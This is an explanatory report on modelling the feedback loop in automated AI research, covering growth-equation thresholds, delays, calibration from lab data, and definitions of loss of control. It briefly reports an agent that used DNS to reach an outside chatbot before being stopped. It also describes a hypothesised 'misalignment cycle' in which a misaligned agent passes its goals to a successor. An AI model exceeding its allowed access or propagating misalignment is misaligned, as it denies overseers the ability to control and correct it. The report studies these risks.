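# Modelling the feedback loop in automated AI research with simulation and systems-safety methods

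## What is the feedback loop, and what would losing control of it mean?

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development work that people did before. At the companies that build the most capable models, a better model can write more of the code and run more of the experiments needed to develop its successor. If the successor is better at that work too, progress may speed up from one generation to the next. Researchers study this feedback loop with two sets of methods that are rarely combined. Economists and forecasters write growth equations and run simulations, mostly to estimate how fast AI capabilities would rise. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, a group of methods with a long record in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing, to identify how the people in charge of a process could lose control of it.

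### One turn of the loop

A laboratory might want its next model to reach a given level of ability with less computing power. A person usually picks the research question. An AI agent (a model that works through a long task by using tools such as a code editor) then writes the training code, runs small experiments and reads the results. Other models scan the agent's activity for harmful behaviour and check its work, and people look at a very small part of what those models flag. Whatever passes review goes into the company's codebase and training methods. Once enough improvements accumulate, senior staff approve a large training run, which produces the successor. The company's own researchers often get the new model before the public does, a stage called internal deployment. The new model then takes over the agent's work in the next round of research.

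*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this work into execution, review and decision-making. Decision-making covers choosing research questions and making go/no-go choices whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as whether to start a costly training run or deploy a model. The division is useful because companies have handed over these jobs to very different extents, execution the most and decision-making the least. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

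Feedback occurs when the output of a process becomes an input to it. Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change. In automated AI research, a better algorithm yields a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model finds the next algorithm sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this the core feedback loop. Balancing feedback counteracts a change. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the same effort later produces less progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, note that such frictions typically bend runaway growth into an S-shaped curve in finite systems, but that nobody knows where the curve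 would bend for automated AI research.

The human steps in the loop slow it down. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in a study cited by Pistillo and colleagues that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As the automated steps get faster, each remaining human step takes up a larger share of the total time, and a company with competitors has more reason to remove it. But these are also the steps at which a person can say no, so the same step may appear as a bottleneck in a growth model and as a safeguard in a hazard analysis.

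### Three ideas that people confuse

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. People may remain involved, although some use the term more narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues note that Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. OpenAI, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, allows for a weaker form with people still in the process. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, which probably explains much of the public disagreement about whether it "has begun".

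Full automation means no person does any of the execution, review or decision-making. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from automatability, the point at which AI systems could make improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. A company might reach that point and still employ people, because regulation requires it or organisations change slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stop growing. A fully automated laboratory might not show it, because each discovery might make the next one so much harder that progress slows anyway. Acceleration also does not require removing people from the research. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, human labour is held constant, and progress can still accelerate if the feedback is strong enough. By their rough calibration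 it is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

The idea of this feedback loop goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines than they can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

Good's "unquestionably" is not justified, because his premise that a machine can improve on itself doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how much effort the next would take. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection, and add that a scarce input could hold back the whole process however clever the machine is. They also define an intelligence explosion much more strictly than most writers do, as capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations behave this way, but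 no physical process could follow them all the way. In looser use, the phrase means any very rapid speed-up driven by AI.

### How far automation has gone

The most quoted figures are ones Anthropic reports about itself. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company stated as of November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. This figure can't rise much further, and it measures code output rather than progress, since a model could write nearly all of a laboratory's code while people supplied all the ideas.

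A second self-reported measure relates more directly to the feedback loop. Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. By Anthropic's count, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company found no measured area at AL5. Pistillo and colleagues still used the August value when writing in November.

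Anthropic derived the 26% figure from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two problems that the company concedes: the field has no standard method, and AI systems help to evaluate the work of AI systems. The average can also understate automation in particular areas. Pistillo and colleagues observe that people may remain marginally involved in most of a company's work while AI already leads every step of one line of research. That one line could matter more to the feedback loop than the company-wide share.

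OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, are more recent and more uneven. In November, the company published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Without help, agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems (the software that runs a finished model). OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers delegate.

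The same report touches on where ideas come from, which counts of code don't measure. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Their colleagues in post-training still credited people with all the ideas they named. This evidence is a handful of recollections, so it supports only the modest claim that AI has started to contribute to ideas in one department.

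METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and found people still in charge. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of these conclusions matched his own, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.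 The faster pace also does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because nobody has tested whether it would continue if the outside inputs stopped growing.

### What it would mean to lose control

The loop's speed does not by itself determine whether it stays under control. Pistillo and colleagues stress that the danger they describe does not depend on an intelligence explosion. They worry that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could help train or test a more capable successor and pass its misalignment on. They call this a "misalignment cycle". It would be a second reinforcing loop, in addition to the one that increases capability. The cycle is so far a hypothesis, which they present as an illustration without estimating its strength.

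Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, give a working definition of loss of control for internal deployment. Under this definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI systems make to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment processes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. This might happen through careless code review, patchy monitoring and a slow drift in policy, without a scheming model or any dramatic failure. The definition's weaknesses are that it sets no threshold for "reliably" or "serious" and that it stops at the company's boundary, so harm to society enters only as a consequence of what the company lets out.

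Apollo Research's taxonomy has three degrees of severity: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Pistillo and colleagues define bounded loss of control as events that could significantly affect homeland security and cause great damage or suffering, but that people could still contain, perhaps with great effort or expense. By implication, deviations are milder and strict loss of control cannot be contained. Such a scale helps a government decide how strongly to respond, but it is less useful for predicting whether a laboratory is heading for trouble, because the grade depends on consequences.

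In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not already settled, and reliably achieve them. Whoever has control must be able to set and revise goals. They also need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. Control can fail at any of these points, and people can lose it without any AI system gaining it, for example when AI merely disrupts something they depend on. As Chin and colleagues acknowledge, loss of control in this broad sense is old and common. The term alone therefore no longer implies a catastrophe, and one has to specify who lost control and at what level.

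A real case shows how much the accounts differ. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. Pistillo and colleagues cite the episode among the year's bounded incidents, which seems too strong a label unless it covers what the agent might have done next. Under Carlucci and colleagues' definition, whether this was a loss of control depends on whether serious harm could have occurred in those hours. Chin and colleagues would probably describe it as a partial failure of the intervention step, at a low level, that left OpenAI's control over its larger goals intact.

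The definition by Carlucci and colleagues is especially useful for modelling because it includes a time limit. Extended from one company's processes to AI systems generally, it defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what AI systems do in time to prevent serious harm. Researchers can use growth models to estimate how quickly the systems change, and studies of oversight to estimate how long people take to notice and act. If the systems change faster but people do not respond faster, the margin for preventing harm shrinks. That margin is the most promising place to connect models of speed with models of control.

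Most existing models cover only one side of it. The table describes each family in its usual form; individual models depart from it.

| Model family | What it takes in | What it puts out | Does human control appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth equations | Research labour, computing power, the current state of algorithms, and how strongly each affects progress | The rate of progress, and whether it rises or fades | No; people appear as labour |
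| Delay models | A growth process plus the time that steps such as training and testing take | The timing of each cycle, and how far waiting slows the loop | Seldom; review can appear as waiting time |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Any numerical model, with a range of values for each uncertain input | A spread of outcomes and how often each occurs | Only if the underlying model includes it |
| Agent-based simulation | Actors such as laboratories and regulators, each with its own state and decision rule | The results of their interaction, such as a race | It can, as a rule for when an actor checks or pauses |
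| Stock-and-flow models | Quantities that accumulate, such as capability or unreviewed work, and the flows that change them | The path of each quantity over time | It can, as review capacity or authority to slow a flow |
| Hazard analysis | A description of who directs what, and what information comes back to them | Unsafe commands, missing feedback, and accounts of how harm could follow | Yes, as the main subject, usually without rates of progress |

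## When does automated research speed itself up without outside help?

Cunningham and colleagues build their growth model in stages, which makes it easy to see what each assumption adds. They start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, who wanted to explain why economic growth had stayed roughly steady even though the number of researchers had risen enormously. He proposed a balancing feedback in which advances get harder to find as research goes on.

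### From the Jones model to AI

In the AI version, the quantity that accumulates is algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, a laboratory needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Ȧ (A with a dot) stands for the amount that A gains in a year. A simple form of the Jones equation is:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^φ

L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and economists usually set it below one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures the net effect of past progress on new research. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, which raises φ, but they also leave fewer easy ideas to find, which lowers it.

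Both exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If φ is 0.4, a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by 0.4%.

Research accelerates only if the growth rate of A, Ȧ/A, rises. This requires each 1% increase in A to raise Ȧ by more than 1%, so the threshold for φ is one. If A rises by 1% and Ȧ by only 0.4%, for example, the growth rate falls. If φ is below one and the number of researchers stays the same, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Steady growth then requires a growing number of researchers.

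Now suppose that AI does some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues add a variable for AI capability, C, to represent the core feedback loop: A raises C, and C speeds up further gains in A. With ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Automated research speeds itself up without outside help when the direct effect of existing algorithms on new progress (the self-loop) and the effect that runs through AI capability add up to more than one.

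### A worked example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the self-loop has a strength of 0.4, so a 1% rise in A directly raises Ȧ by 0.4%. The same rise also makes models 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to Ȧ. Strengths multiply along a loop because each link acts only on what the previous link passes on, so this second route adds 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4% to Ȧ. For small changes, the contributions of separate routes add up, so the 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by 0.8% in total. Because Ȧ rises by a smaller percentage than A, A's percentage growth rate falls.

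If AI becomes better at research and the value of that link rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loop through capability contributes 0.72. The total is then 1.12, so growth accelerates. The break-even value for the link is 0.75, which makes the total 1.

Both cases have a positive feedback loop, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, as Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains. With a total of 0.8, each doubling of A takes about 15% longer than the last, and after ten doublings the next one takes four times as long as the first. With a total of 1.12, each doubling takes about 8% less time. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about twelve and a half years.

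No real laboratory could grow to infinity by a fixed date. The equation gives this result because its elasticities never change and improvements feed back into research instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. So a total above one is best read as meaning that progress is speeding up for now.

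Rearranging the condition makes it easier to compare with data:

ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) > 1

The numerator is the strength of the loop through AI capability. The denominator is the shortfall that this loop has to make up, because the self-loop alone falls short of one. The example gives 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 before the change and 0.72 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2 after it. (The recursive reproduction number, from a related model, is a similar ratio of feedback to rising difficulty.)

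### Bottlenecks

AI systems need other inputs to do research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between human researchers, experimental compute (the chips that run trial versions of an idea) and inference compute (the chips that run the AI researchers). Training compute and data also affect how capable the resulting model is.

Economists normally choose a formula for how these inputs combine and then estimate how easily one can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried this for labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive and avoid choosing a formula. They argue that nobody understands the differences between human and AI research abilities well enough to choose one, and that the condition requires only the elasticity of progress to capability, which might be measurable directly.

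Measuring an elasticity avoids having to guess it, but a value measured today may not hold next year. If a laboratory gets much better AI researchers but no more chips, the agents have to queue to run experiments, and extra capability adds less and less to progress. In the worked example, the acceleration would end if the elasticity of progress with respect to capability fell from 0.9 to just under 0.75. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, ties the speed-up in any research field to the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Better AI improves only some of these factors.

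A shortage of training compute could weaken the other link, from algorithms to capability. Some algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues write down an extreme case, with T for training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

While A is smaller than T, better algorithms make better models. Once A reaches T, further discoveries add nothing, and capability stays at T² until someone buys more chips. It is unclear whether the real world works this way. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge runs because they expected to do huge runs. If so, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might find algorithms that suit smaller runs.

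Data could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of web text looks like a one-off gain, but AI systems could plausibly help design the practice tasks that laboratories use in later stages of training, so this bottleneck might ease as AI improves.

### Why acceleration might come in spurts

AI probably helps with some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Even if the process came to need no compute at all, the total would still be 50. At the start, a 1% improvement in the AI-assisted process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold gain it raises it by only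 0.09%. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall, unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If the code that runs on a laboratory's chips achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster. New model architectures take far more resources to test. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples by clearing the low-hanging fruit.

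A METR experiment is consistent with this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, by their own estimates, and returns to spending on people fell off much more slowly. The agents' performance curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence.

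The model also includes a loop through efficiency. If AI finds ways to run AI models with less compute, a laboratory can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they can search for further improvements. This loop adds to the total feedback and could push it over the threshold when the loop through capability falls just short. But it only helps if extra AI effort keeps producing results, and in the NanoGPT experiment extra effort soon stopped producing them.

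### Faster research without a faster economy

So far capability has been a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also split it into narrow capability, useful for improving algorithms, and broad capability, useful for economic work in general. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for accelerating research. A laboratory could therefore see algorithmic progress accelerate while its models improved at work such as law or nursing no faster than before.

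Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to it and whether that share is changing. Cunningham and colleagues call the rate of change a "superelasticity" and add it to the total. In the worked example, the total was 1.12. If the carry-over falls by 0.2% for every 1% rise in A, the total for broad capability is 1.12 − 0.2 = 0.92, so broad capability slows down while research speeds up. A shortage of data on messy real-world tasks could cause this fall.

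The split is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues admit. Narrow research might produce a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything. But if the gains did stay narrow, the acceleration would probably show up only in the laboratory's own records and not in the economic statistics available to outsiders.

### The loop through revenue and chips

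Cunningham and colleagues also add economic output, Y, which can stand for a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Better models raise Y, which pays for more compute and data, and these improve the models further. They regard it as self-evident that this is already happening at the level of a single company. "Self-sustaining" has a looser meaning in this version because growth in computing power is now part of the loop rather than outside help.

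When several quantities accumulate at once, there is no single elasticity to compare with one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a general condition for such networks. It uses a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each quantity that accumulates. Each entry is an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly addition to one quantity rises when another is 1% larger. For one particular mix of percentage increases, each quantity's yearly addition rises by the same multiple of that quantity's own increase. Growth accelerates if this multiple, the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, exceeds one.

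In another made-up example, the two quantities are algorithms and chips. The algorithms' own loop has a strength of 0.8 and the chips' own loop 0.5, so neither would accelerate alone. But 1% more chips adds 0.4% to algorithmic progress, and 1% better algorithms adds 0.3% to the number of chips the company buys each year. The dominant eigenvalue is about 1.03, so the two accelerate together. With only two quantities, a shortcut gives the same answer. The system accelerates if the product of the cross-links (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) is larger than the product of the amounts by which the separate loops fall short of one (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10). If the 0.3 were 0.2, the product of the cross-links would be 0.08 and growth would slow.

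In the full version, the eigenvalue condition becomes a sum of three channels that has to exceed one:

- the core loop between algorithms and capability;
- revenue that pays for training compute and data, which raise capability directly;
- revenue that pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up algorithmic progress.

The channel through training compute and data doesn't involve algorithmic research at all, so in principle capability could accelerate through spending alone.

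Cunningham and colleagues don't calibrate this version, because it needs five more elasticities and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Local opposition also ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count they cite.

### How strong is the feedback now?

For the calibration, Cunningham and colleagues go back to fixed computing power and combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort (R). They assume that all kinds of effort run into diminishing returns in the same way, which lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI research will do. The condition is then a product of three terms:

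return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that each 1% of growth in research effort eventually produces. If progress is steady, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They take research effort to have tripled each year too, because staff numbers at leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown at roughly that rate. These equal growth rates give a return of 1.

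The estimate of ε(C, A), the effect of better algorithms on capability, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In a regression across AI models, the index rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, which is an elasticity of about 6.5 in the units of the feedback-loop model. The estimate assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute.

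They have almost no evidence for the middle term, the effect of capability on research effort, so they work out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

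For comparison, they roughly estimate how much AI has raised engineers' productivity over the past two years. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with Claude Code, its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

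Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The survey and the 16-point gap also involve different models. Other measures give different results when spread over the same 16 points. Technical workers in a METR survey from early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Even if that increase were all productivity, which it surely isn't, it would come to 13% per point.

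So the estimates of what AI contributes all fall below the 15% threshold, but the threshold is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, from 2026, which puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year across all model development, whereas the threefold figure covers only pre-training. With tenfold growth in efficiency and no change in the growth of effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. That is below the 9% estimate of AI's contribution, so the loop would already be self-sustaining.

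Spending on AI researchers raises the threshold instead. Cunningham and colleagues assume that inference was still a small part of research budgets, but they note that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. At $600 a day, that would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. If effort has grown faster than the calibration assumes, each unit of effort has produced less progress, and the threshold is above 15%. If inference made up 10% of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, the threshold would be about 20%.

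A different way to estimate the middle term suggests that the threshold is further off. Under certain assumptions about how companies spend money, ε(R, C) equals the share of research spending that goes to inference, multiplied by a measure of how well better AI researchers can substitute for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3, based on research published in 2023. Even at the top of that range, inference would have to make up at least half of research spending for ε(R, C) to reach 0.15. No laboratory publishes its share, but half seems very unlikely today.

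Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and present it as a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, the effect is probably growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Averaging the effect since early 2025 could therefore understate the effect of the next ECI point. The formula for the return to research also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable if progress starts to accelerate, which is when people would most want to use it.

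After this calibration, METR reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown almost twice as fast since October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that this estimate comes "with substantial uncertainty". This makes it more plausible that the feedback has strengthened, but it doesn't establish that the total is above one, since computing power was growing too.

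Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who raise a version of this objection. They argue that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause of the acceleration. Both could be right, since training is only one use of compute, and more spending on experiments or on running agents would also speed up research. METR's result also concerns well-specified tasks, where we would expect acceleration first under the narrow version of the model.

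### What laboratories could publish

Much of this uncertainty is about facts that AI companies know or could find out. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its research is automated or how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments. Cunningham and colleagues match each unknown in their model with data that would help estimate it. The table lists the main items.

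| Unknown in the model | What outsiders have now | What laboratories could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold a year (pre-training at small scale) to tenfold (all of model development) | Training compute for models since 2024; efficiency at several scales |
| Growth in research effort | Total headcount and rough estimates of compute spending | Researchers and engineers separately, by seniority; yearly research spending with a suitable price index |
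| Inference share of research spending | Almost nothing | Spending on inference by research area and over time |
| How far labour can replace experimental compute | Inconclusive estimates | Trials that give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or a survey of managers |
| Effect of capability on research effort | Surveys, counts of code, benchmark results | Randomised trials of better models; agents' results on real training problems |

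The survey of managers would be the cheapest to carry out. Managers would estimate how much more progress their team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, compute is the bottleneck, and a large supply of AI researchers would not help much either. Managers may guess badly, but there is currently almost nothing to check their guesses against.

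Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* turns the equations into a web game and a tool for trying out different elasticities. Paradigm, an investment firm, chose the game's values for teaching and warns against treating the results as a forecast.

### Where people appear in the equations

This model represents people only as research labour, L. An hour spent checking an agent's code counts the same as an hour spent writing code. If a laboratory stopped checking and progress sped up, the equations would show a gain and no loss. The model also has no variable for whether anyone can stop a training run or undo a change.

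Cunningham and colleagues warn, outside their equations, that sudden jumps in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. For future work, they suggest modelling the decision to automate research, which their current model takes as given. This would be a natural place to include control, since a company could decide to automate only as much work as its staff can check.

The threshold is also hard to use as a warning about control because the condition contains no unit of time. A total of 1.12 means that each doubling is quicker than the last, whether the first takes a month or ten years. A total of 0.8 means that each doubling is slower than the last, but it can be dangerous too. If the first doubling of A took a week, A would be 32 times higher in under seven weeks. A review team that needs a month to assess a new model would have fallen far behind by then, even though the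 process never met the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

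## How do delays, limits and links between laboratories change the loop?

A better training method speeds up research only once researchers are using a model trained with it, but the elasticity condition treats this feedback as immediate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds the delay to a growth model and also allows for gains that never reach researchers.

The model follows one quantity, x, the research capability of a laboratory's AI systems. It rises as the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard falls. Five other quantities determine how it changes:

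- baseline research productivity, r, which sets how fast x would rise without any feedback;
- recursive gain, a, the boost that more capable AI would give to research if nothing got in the way;
- operational closure, χ (chi), the share of that boost that survives testing, integration and deployment;
- hardening, σ (sigma), the rate at which research gets less productive as x rises, because the remaining improvements are harder to find;
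- delay, τ (tau), the time before an improvement returns as more productive research.

Operational closure differs from autonomy. A laboratory can have a high χ with many people in the process if those people check and adopt AI-generated work efficiently, while a fully autonomous system has a low χ if its ideas keep failing their tests.

### When a head start grows

Suppose a lucky discovery makes a laboratory's model slightly better than it would otherwise have been. The next improvement is now harder to find, which slows research. After a delay, the better model also makes research more productive. If this productivity gain is larger than the slowdown, the model's initial advantage grows.

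With a recursive gain of 3, a hardening of 2 and a χ of 0.5, a head start of 0.01 in x makes research about 2% less productive. The feedback later raises productivity by 0.5 × 3 × 1% = 1.5%. This offsets only three quarters of the loss, so the head start fades. If the laboratory gets better at testing and integrating AI-generated work, and χ rises to 0.8, the feedback adds 2.4%, which is more than the loss.

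The recursive reproduction number is this ratio of feedback to hardening:

R = χa / σ

The reproduction number R is 0.75 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The name comes from epidemiology, where it is the number of new infections that each infected person causes. If x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and there is no delay, R passes one exactly when the elasticity total does.

A value below one means only that a small extra gain has less and less effect with each development cycle. Capability still rises, and AI may have raised it a good deal by contributing to research.

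### Why speed and self-amplification differ

Burtsev writes the change in a small head start, ξ (xi), as:

ξ̇(t) = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

The laboratory's current pace of progress is v. The first term is the loss from harder research, and the second is the gain from the head start one delay ago. If more staff or computing power doubles the pace, both terms double. The head start changes faster, but the same term remains larger, so R stays the same.

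The delay limits how fast the head start can grow. If it grows at a rate λ, the equation becomes:

1 + λ / (vσ) = R × e^(−λτ)

For any positive λ, the left side is greater than one, so the right side must be too, which requires λ to be below ln(R)/τ. In other words, each trip round the loop takes at least τ and can multiply a head start by at most R. With an R of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the head start can grow by at most 20% every six months, so it takes at least 1.9 years to double.

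At a realistic pace, a head start might take far longer to double. In Burtsev's baseline, x starts out rising by 1/24 a year, and with an R of 1.2 the doubling takes about 44 years. Ten times the pace cuts this to about 6.2 years and a hundred times to about 2.3, but no pace gets it below 1.9. These figures assume that χ, a and σ stay constant, which they would not over 44 years. They still show why a laboratory could pass R = 1 without anyone noticing, since the growth rate of a head start passes smoothly through zero at that threshold. A well-funded laboratory can also progress very quickly with an R below 1, so its speed could be mistaken for a sign that it has passed the threshold. Burtsev therefore wants researchers to estimate the feedback and the hardening over several development cycles, because the slope of a benchmark curve cannot separate them.

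*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long it would take to detect acceleration in a related model without a delay. It assumes an observer who sees every improvement arrive and knows in advance how strong any acceleration would be, which makes detection unrealistically easy. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, or about 6.6 months, to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. About ten months then remain before the model's equations reach infinity. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months to arrive, leaving less than two months.

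### What the delay prevents

A separate model with a delay in the same paper leads to the same limit. The size of the AI workforce depends on how good the algorithms were one delay ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good they are now. Li and colleagues use estimates from a working paper by Chan and colleagues that amount to an R of about 1.39. Without a delay, if efficiency initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, it reaches infinity in about 17 months. With any fixed delay, it never does, because the AI workforce for each delay period is already determined when that period begins.

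Growth in this model is still very fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A hundredfold gain would become ten-thousandfold in that time, and hundred-millionfold after another 6.4 months. Li and colleagues present these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

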